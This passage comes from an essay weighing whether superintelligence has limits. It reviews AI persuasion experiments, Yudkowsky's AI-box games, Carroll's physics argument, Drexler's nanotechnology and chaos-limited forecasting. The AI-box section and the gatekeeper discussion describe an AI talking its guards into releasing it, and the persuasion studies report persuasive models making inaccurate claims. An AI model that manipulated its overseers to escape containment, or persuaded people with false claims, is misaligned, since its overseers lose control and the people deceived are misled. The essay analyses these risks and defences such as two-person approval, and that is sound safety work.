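*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, involved 76,977 British adults. Each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points.

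Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the trend did not level off over the range tested. But at that rate, an attacker relying on size alone would need about two million times as much computing power to gain another 10 points.

Changes in later training made models more persuasive with fewer resources. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, but added less than a point for the leading commercial models.

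The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers tried eight instructions, several based on psychological theories. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique based on listening and sharing personal stories, both did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

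About 30% of the checkable claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

The winning method was nothing like magic, though it surprised people who expected the sophisticated techniques to win. Anyone reading the transcripts could see what the AI was doing. The researchers predicted that AI could use this method to out-argue elite human persuaders, because no human can produce so much information so quickly.

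### AI against skilled persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the prediction within a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters, on ten British policy issues. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, and the best performers could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
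|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | – | About 10 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

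None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI. Among listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

The most informative result is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. These models apparently had an advantage because they said more, not because they had found a hidden weakness in the human mind. A defender who can limit how much an AI writes, and how fast, can therefore remove most of that advantage.

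This doesn't rule out a weakness in the human mind that nobody has properly looked for. The program that found the ring attack in Go trained against a frozen copy of its opponent, but nobody can reset a person and try again. An attacker might practise on simulated people instead. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an early simulator that updates a listener's beliefs after each message. How well such practice would work depends on how closely the simulation resembles the target.

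Current models also seem to make little use of what is in a particular person's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which the persuader had to find out what a simulated target knew and wanted, and humans did better than the models. Critics can take this result, along with the tiny gain from personal information, as a sign that individual minds have few special weaknesses, but it could equally mean that today's models are bad at finding them.

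The two large studies weakly suggest that the effect may be levelling off. The AI's effect in 2026 was 13 points, only slightly above the best model's 11.8 in 2025 and below the 15.9 that the earlier study estimated for an ideal combination of methods, even though the 2026 experiments included newer and more capable models. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues. If it holds up, the limit may be how much a short chat can change anyone's views.

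Most of the change also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits how much a single conversation can change a society's politics, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who needs someone to act the same day, for example by opening a door.

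Conversations in both studies ended after at most ten exchanges, so the studies do not show what weeks of daily contact would do. There is also less evidence on speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* reports that AI also persuaded people in spoken conversations, but that group had only 24 participants.

Understanding offers some protection. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 42% lower than a control group's. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. This is roughly what we would expect under the thesis of diminishing returns to astonishment, but a guard who gave in that often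 would still be unreliable.

### The AI-box games

Long before these experiments, Yudkowsky tried to show that people cannot safely keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, because it would persuade them to let it out. Someone had told him that no words could make them act against a firm resolution. He offered to play the AI in a text conversation, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if the gatekeeper did not let the AI out.

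*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, summarises the rules. The conversation lasts two hours, and the gatekeeper can win simply by refusing to release the AI for that long. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly releases the AI.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he won the first two games, for $10 and $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars, and he won one more game and lost two before he stopped. He says he used "no super-clever special trick". In his view, people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them just haven't found one yet.

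That is a fair reply to people who think no such argument exists, since even one win counts against that claim. But three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and his opponents were volunteers interested in the question. He also made secrecy a condition of playing, so that nobody could read the transcript and say they would have acted differently. Nobody else can therefore check whether his method would work on a real guard or only in a game, where releasing the AI does no harm. The games are better evidence that people overestimate their ability to resist persuasion than that a superintelligence would get out.

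### The prediction about self-interest

These experiments partly test a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They argued that humans are already close to the limit set by irreducible error.

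The nearest test is the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence. They objected to an earlier test that asked people to give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They are right that giving away a pound is very different from handing over your savings or a password. The humans competing with the AI also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, so a team with good prepared answers might have done much better.

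So the prediction has held, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. If experts were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI should not have beaten them by several points on opinions, or tripled their effect on donations. An AI's effect on opinions may also be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of petitions and donations, found that the two effects can be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which were the models' strength in changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

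A direct test would require researchers to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics board should allow, but human fraudsters do this regularly. Even if the prediction were correct, it would be only modestly reassuring, because an AI that was only as persuasive as they are could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

### One chosen person

An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14, or that one person in seven moved by nearly 100 and the rest not at all. Someone attacking a particular organisation cares a great deal about the difference. Flashing lights, for example, are harmless to most people but can cause a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, so a trial on ordinary volunteers might record an average effect close to zero.

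An attacker can also choose whom to approach. An appeal that works on only one employee in 200 would almost certainly work on somebody in a company of 1,000, as long as the attacker could try everyone without anyone raising the alarm. The attacker could spend months on the most promising person, learn their debts and grievances, offer money, or pretend to be a colleague. The experiments allowed none of this. They measured what strangers could do in a few minutes, mostly with honest-looking arguments.

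The volunteers also differed from a real target in ways that favoured the persuaders. They had agreed to take part, had little to lose, and had no reason to be on their guard. Someone who controls access to a dangerous AI would have training, colleagues to consult and a rule against doing what the AI asks. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may also be unable to reach its targets.

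An organisation can make persuasion attacks harder by requiring two people to approve any important action. If an attacker had an independent 2% chance of persuading each person, it would have a 0.04% chance of persuading both. But if the same argument works on everyone with the same training, the second person adds very little protection. The second approver should therefore have a different background and, if possible, never talk to the AI.

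## Known physical laws, and molecular machines as a test case

Physicists may understand ordinary matter much better than psychologists understand the mind. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that we completely know the laws behind everyday life. If he is right, a superintelligence will not beat us with an unknown force or particle. His argument is probably the strongest anyone has made that understanding a domain can rule out surprises.

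Carroll's "everyday life" includes all of biology, chemistry and technology, and even the nuclear reactions that make the Sun shine. The laws he means are what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields.

### Why a missing force would have shown up

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that the leading minds of many eras, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists who came after Newton, would also have said that they understood the physics of everyday life. In an earlier magazine article, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, Carroll himself concedes that physicists are infamous for announcing that they have nearly figured everything out, only to be shocked by a revolutionary discovery.

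His answer is that the current theory specifies where it might fail, which Newton's never did. Newton's law of gravity turned out to be wrong where gravity is very strong. But before anyone tested it, it could just as well have been wrong where gravity is very weak, or for fast objects, or for antimatter. The Core Theory is an "effective field theory", which describes what happens below a certain energy without requiring anyone to know what happens above it. Unknown physics at high energies changes the predictions only through corrections that shrink as the energy falls:

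size of a typical correction ≈ (*E* / Λ)^2

Here *E* is the energy per particle, and Λ is the energy up to which physicists have thoroughly tested the theory, about 10^11 electronvolts. Most chemistry involves energies below 10 electronvolts, where the correction is at most about one part in 10^20. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms, for example, takes 3.6 electronvolts. Reactions in the Sun involve at most about 10^8 electronvolts, so the correction there is at most about one part in a million. The formula assumes that no correction has an enormous coefficient, which physicists expect but have not proved.

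This limits how far the known particles can deviate from the theory, but there might also be unknown ones. Carroll argues against those using a property of the theory called crossing symmetry. If a new particle can bounce off an electron, then colliding an electron with its antiparticle must sometimes create the new particle. Physicists can therefore use accelerators to search for anything that affects ordinary matter, even if they don't know what to look for.

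One such search measured how fast a particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of lighter particle it can decay into. Physicists express the result as a number of neutrino types. They know of three, and the measurement gave 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008. So there is no unknown particle below about half the Z boson's mass that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. This rules out even particles that interact very weakly, since only about one of the roughly 10^21 neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime interacts with an atom in the body. Heavier particles may exist, but astronomical limits on dark matter allow at most about three per litre of space.

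A new force could be too weak to detect between two particles and still add up over large objects, as gravity does. Physicists have looked for such a force by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials.

| Range of the new force | Strongest force that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | A thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetres | About the same as gravity |
| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity, but only 10^-27 of electromagnetism |
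| The width of an atom | A millionth of electromagnetism |

The gravity between two people is already far too weak for them to feel. The limits are looser at shorter ranges, but ordinary electrical forces would be far stronger than any force those limits allow.

### What the argument assumes and leaves out

Carroll assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, that distant events do not affect each other directly, and that the world is entirely physical. He lists ways he could be wrong. For example, a force might appear only when particles are arranged in a particular way, as in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, though he sees little reason to.

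He also leaves out black holes, the early universe, dark matter and possibly neutron stars. These gaps would be hard for an attacker on Earth to use. Any undiscovered particles would either interact too weakly to manipulate or need a multibillion-dollar accelerator to make, and then decay almost at once. Carroll thinks the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947, although physicists have discovered many particles since. That is good evidence for diminishing returns to astonishment, at least in fundamental physics.

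But Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we also understand higher levels such as psychology or economics. The air conditioner works because compressing a gas heats it. That fact follows from the Core Theory, but someone who had only the theory's equations would still have to work it out. So we can be missing a rule about gases, brains or memory chips even if we are not missing any particle or force.

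### What the known laws still allow

Transistors and lasers broke no law that physicists knew in 1930. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. He was right about both. An exact description of 300 particles, each with just two possible states, can require 2^300 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore rely on approximations and experiments.

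In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has derived the equations for how water flows from the quantum equation that governs its molecules. He expects that many new kinds of phenomena are hidden in theories we already have, and that a superintelligence would discover many of them. Public-key cryptography was an earlier discovery of this kind. Its inventors needed only a new idea about computation, not new facts about the world.

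Nielsen's notes on *The varieties of material existence* describe a surprise of this kind within physics. Around 1980 physicists thought they knew what a phase of matter was, but then they found phases that did not fit, including one in which electrons moving together act as though each carried a third of its normal charge. Although the experimenters knew every relevant law, a physicist told Gizmodo that this "flabbergasted" them, since nothing in the material has a charge that small.

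Quanta Magazine reported in 2018 that theorists had classified a huge range of the phases of matter possible in one or two dimensions and hoped eventually to list them all. If they succeed, they will have ruled out surprises in the consequences of physical laws as well as in the laws themselves, though only for phases of matter.

The opposing view comes from the writer who imagined asking an AI for advice on making paperclips. He expects that inventions shaped by the same laws will look familiar, even if a superintelligence designs them. Any power industry has to get its energy from somewhere, such as the Sun, the Earth's heat or the tides, and then move it to where people use it. A heat engine can turn at most this fraction of its heat into work:

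maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

A heat engine running between 900 and 300 kelvin can convert at most two thirds of its heat into work. If engineers already get 45%, no amount of intelligence can raise the engine's efficiency by more than about half.

This is a precise example of diminishing returns, but it limits only heat engines working between those temperatures. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces, on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But the bomb was nuclear, and a nuclear reaction can release millions of times as much energy as a chemical one. Carroll's argument covers nuclear reactions, so a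 jump of that size today would have to come from a new use of known forces.

### Drexler's proposal

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test of these two views because it relies only on known laws and its inventor worked it out in detail. It also matters to the magic argument because Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, presents it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He describes machines like bacteria, but made of something like diamond, which copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. The bound fails if nobody can build such machines.

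The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen place and press it there so that it bonds, a process called mechanosynthesis. In a factory the size of a desktop, small devices would join molecules into parts, and successively larger devices would join those parts into objects large enough to see, which could include more factories.

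Molecular machines would have to work quickly to be practical. A cube of diamond one micrometre across, about the size of a bacterium, contains roughly 180 billion atoms. A machine that placed two atoms a minute would need about 170,000 years to build it. Drexler expected a million operations a second, which would cut the time to about a day. If a machine of that size could copy itself once a day, one machine would become a tonne of machines in 58 days.

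The machine would also have to be extremely reliable. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a structure that needs 1,000 steps would come out perfect about once in 23,000 attempts. Drexler answers that the reactions could be as reliable as switching in a computer, and that good designs would tolerate some broken parts.

### The exchange with Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without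 them, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do the job but pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would not use enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart the rest of the time would prevent most unwanted reactions.

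In his last letter, Smalley wrote that nobody could get precise chemistry from "simple mechanical motion along a few degrees of freedom". Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since he had never relied on them. The objection that only a short list of reactions would work was much better, because neither man could settle how many would by appealing to a law of physics. The New Atlantis (2004) reported soon afterwards that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but that was a low standard, since nobody had built anything he proposed either.

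### What happened when people tried

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how far the research had got. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, found that the main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. Its members wanted a desktop factory that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into diamond-like products. They hoped to finish the first three of their four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

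All the publications they listed were theoretical. titotal examined one that describes simulations of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool cannot grip its load and let go. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon bonded easily to the surface but tended to come away with the tool when it was pulled back. The best version of the tool failed four times out of five. The tools could also fuse with each other. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation left the carbon in place every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

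The only experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images of the surface. The microscope's tip had to be atomically sharp, and whenever it was damaged the researchers had to repair it on a different material and move it back. They switched to silicon and had more success. titotal concluded that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone could build one at all.

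Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote about Cortés, replied under the post that this missed the main question of whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material possible? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is some self-copying machine more impressive than natural microbes possible, in any material? | About 95% | Above 95% |
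| Could a million superintelligences build something of this kind within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Both said their numbers were guesses, and they defined "more impressive" slightly differently. They nearly agreed that physics allows something better than a bacterium. They disagreed mostly about diamond and about how long the work would take. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because a secret project would have to either work at the speed of human laboratory staff or spend years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo imagined an open project with a nation of obedient workers, which he thought could build such a laboratory in a year or two.

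Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because the old word made people worry that nobody knew how to build a diamond lattice. The new term makes his lower bound easier to defend, since many materials have strong covalent bonds, but it may also lower the bound. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that much of the supposed advantage of diamond-like machines comes from their being stiff enough to put every atom in exactly the right place. Softer machines would depend on chance collisions and constant repair, much as living cells do.

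### Carbon placed by machine in 2026

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes a later advance, in which researchers mechanically placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. The researchers reversed this arrangement, using tall molecules standing on a surface as the tips and a flat-ended silicon chip held above them as the workpiece. Because chemists had designed and made the molecules, the researchers had a much better idea of what was at the end of each tool than Moriarty's group had.

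The researchers first removed hydrogen from a chosen spot on the chip to make that spot reactive. They then repeatedly brought the chip towards a molecule carrying two carbon atoms and pulled it away. A second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), reports that such tools can remove silicon as well as add carbon.

These results count against the strongest version of Smalley's objection. The second paper describes tools that were lined up beforehand and then moved only straight towards the surface and back. This very simple motion produced arrangements of carbon and silicon that nobody had reported before. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin, so there was no liquid water. But Smalley's short list has grown by only a few reactions. The tools also partly support him, since they are carefully designed molecules, somewhat similar to the enzyme-like tool he said Drexler would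 need.

titotal had written in 2023 that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. That is no longer true on silicon. A self-copying factory is still a very long way off, since it would need a far longer list of reactions and would have to carry them out millions of times faster, presumably without a microscope cooled almost to absolute zero.

### A surprise that somebody foresaw

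Drexler published his proposal forty years ago, so nanotechnology cannot itself be the unimagined strategy that the magic argument is about. Nielsen makes the general point that if we can describe a route to disaster in detail, it does not take a superhuman mind to think of it. He also observes that people imagined flying machines, lasers and computers years or even centuries before anyone could build them. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because it means that people can foresee some of the largest technological changes, although we cannot infer from these examples how many they failed to foresee.

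We can learn more from the dispute about whether experts can recognise a plan that would work. Smalley and Drexler both knew all the relevant laws. Smalley had read Drexler's work and concluded that the machines were impossible, while Drexler concluded that they were practical. More than twenty years later, well-informed people still disagree. If someone eventually builds a nanofactory, Smalley will have failed to see that a design would work, much like the 10th-century householder with the blueprint, even though he knew the physics. If nobody can build one, he was right to dismiss the idea, but most people could not have known that from his arguments.

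Unexplored consequences can also surprise the attacker. The theorists spent years working out how a tool could release its carbon, and then the experimenters could not get a clear image of the surface. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. A superintelligence would presumably avoid many of these mistakes, but it would still need some experiments, because good simulations of even small pieces of matter can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and are still approximations.

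## The limits of prediction: chaos, noise and scarce data

Better simulations could replace some experiments, but certain systems magnify small errors so quickly that no simulation can predict them far ahead. If the outcome of a conflict depended mostly on such systems, a superintelligence would gain little from its extra intelligence.

### How quickly a forecast fails

A system is chaotic if two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. The gap between them grows exponentially, so if a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ, then after time *t*:

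error ≈ δ × e^(λ*t*)

The rate of growth, λ, is called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it very slowly. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ to the horizon, about ten times as long as the error takes to double. If errors double every day, that adds about ten days, and adding another ten would require another thousandfold improvement in precision.

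Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and spaced *L* = 5 cm apart. If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, it hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least *d*/*R*. The reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error is at least 2*L*/*R* = 5 times as large as before. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, and the forecaster can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk.

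Heninger is wrong to argue that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids knowing a pinball's starting position more finely than the width of an atom. The principle would allow an 80-gram steel ball to have a position definite to about 10^-17 metres, although the thermal motion of its atoms would blur the position well before that limit. The mistake hardly matters, as the table shows.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds the disk's radius |
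|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| 10^-17 metres | 22 |

Improving precision from an atom's width to a ten-millionth of that lets us predict only ten more bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce, but neither could predict the thirtieth.

AI can forecast simple chaotic systems further ahead than one might expect. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) compares 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems and reports that the best stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. In one Lyapunov time a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so over 24 of them it grows about 26 billion times. Forecasting that far is possible with clean data from a computer, but hardly with measurements of a real battlefield. Stochastic Lifestyle's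 *How chaotic is chaos?* treats claims of accuracy beyond about one Lyapunov time as dubious. This seems too strict, since an error of one part in a million takes 11.5 Lyapunov times to reach one part in ten, although a learned model also makes new errors at every step.

Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can no longer predict its details. For example, they know how often it rains in London in May, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next May. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably. They think a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but could not recover the details that chaos has destroyed.

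### What AI did for weather forecasts

The weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere give a worse forecast than historical averages for the place. Even a nearly perfect forecaster probably couldn't predict much further ahead. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe simulations in which tiny disturbances grow inside storm clouds, spread, and alter even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

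Forecasts could still improve within that limit. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather instead of calculating from the laws of physics. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy, up to ten days ahead. Meteorologists had spent decades refining the physics-based models, but at some ranges their forecasts were not yet close to the limit.

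The improvement did not remove the two-week limit. AI weather models may also be a poor guide to where the limit lies. In an earlier study described in Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, Selz and Craig found that such models failed to capture the butterfly effect. A model in which small errors do not grow as they should could make the weather look predictable much further ahead than it is. Some researchers want to re-examine the two-week figure, which is the purpose of the call for papers *Revisiting Butterfly Effect, Multiscale Dynamics, and Predictability*.

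### Claims that intelligence has a ceiling

Chaos limits performance on particular tasks. Several writers have argued that a similar limit applies to intelligence in general, or to most tasks that matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction about persuasion came up earlier, base their argument on irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no amount of intelligence can remove. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score will on average be:

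expected score = (*p* − *q*)^2 + *q*(1 − *q*)

Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, can expect 0.21, so nearly all of the error is irreducible. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many important tasks are like this and that trained people are already near the limit.

However, *q* depends on what the forecaster can observe. Polls might justify 70% confidence in an election's outcome, and also reading the campaigns' private messages might raise that to 95%. Error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of data, and a capable opponent would try to get better data.

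The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general claim in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet regards intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since polishing a ball that is already nearly round changes very little. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these by using tools.

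Such a bound must exist for any fixed task and fixed data, since nobody can extract more information than the data contain. Chollet's claim also requires people to be close to that bound. Engineers can calculate how close a heat engine is to its maximum efficiency, but nobody has done the equivalent calculation for human thought. Where researchers can check how close people are, the answer varies by domain, as it did between checkers and chess.

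In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares the usual picture of a superintelligence to the hero of *Doctor Who*, who always finds a clever way out because the scriptwriters have put one there. He thinks most hard problems in reality have no shortcut that is orders of magnitude better than what people already do, because of chaos, limited data, and P ≠ NP. He adds that a large enough handicap defeats any player, and that in the strategy game *StarCraft* a 30-second head start might be enough for a great human player to beat a superintelligence. He therefore expects a lone machine facing all of humanity to lose.

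This is a good argument against assuming that a way out always exists, but a weaker argument that none does. Few computer scientists expected the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, although Hoel could fairly reply that it is useless for any puzzle of practical size. P ≠ NP is also unproved, and it concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, whereas an attacker needs to solve only one case and can choose an easy one. The games at material odds support Hoel's point about large handicaps, but they also show that experts can misjudge how large a handicap has to be. Hoel also assumes a single machine with almost no resources, which excludes Karnofsky's scenario of millions of copies.

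In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram describes a limit that would apply even with perfect data. He studies cellular automata, in which each step produces a new row of coloured cells by applying a simple rule to neighbouring cells in the previous row. He believes that for some rules there is no quicker way to find the thousandth row than to work out all the rows before it. He calls this computational irreducibility.

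Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find a shortcut. He showed it 32 million examples of an automaton 64 cells wide and asked it to continue the pattern. The network did well where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it was often vaguely right but got the details wrong, and one wrong cell tends to cause errors in all the steps that follow. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about what a larger one could do. The theoretical argument is stronger, but it rules out only shortcuts. An opponent with a faster computer could still run the automaton step by step and get the answer first.

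Wolfram's view also gives less support to the thesis of diminishing returns than it seems to. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" in which shortcuts exist, and that science consists largely of finding them. If he is right, there will always be more pockets to find, and they will keep surprising people even in a domain whose rules are all known. An attacker would be limited to these pockets, but might know of some that the defender does not.

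Another argument is that intelligence matters less as plans get longer. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that short-term work rewards intelligence more than long-term leadership does. The data may show only that voters and company boards choose leaders for other qualities. AI Impacts adds that a plan's length should be adjusted for how chaotic the situation is. For example, an eclipse centuries away is easier to predict than next month's weather.

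### Whether people are already near the limit

Kaj Sotala gives the most direct answer to these arguments in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that complex environments limit prediction, but points out that this doesn't show that people are close to the limit. His best evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the top performers, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than everyone else predicted events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Before the tournament, it would have been easy to blame the ordinary forecasters' mistakes on the unpredictability of world events.

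Sotala also cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people imagining how a situation will develop rarely track more than about three causes and six steps. A machine could track thousands. Sotala does not know how much that would help, and experience with superforecasters suggests that judgement may matter more than the number of factors tracked.

AI systems have since provided a better test, because Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, that they made about persuasion.

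At first AI was clearly worse than top human forecasters. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years to match them, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about future events. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. That gap is larger than it looks, because by the formula above a forecaster would lose that much by being about 13 percentage points off the true chance every time.

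The gap had nearly closed by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites. Cowen's estimate was evidently much better than Silver's.

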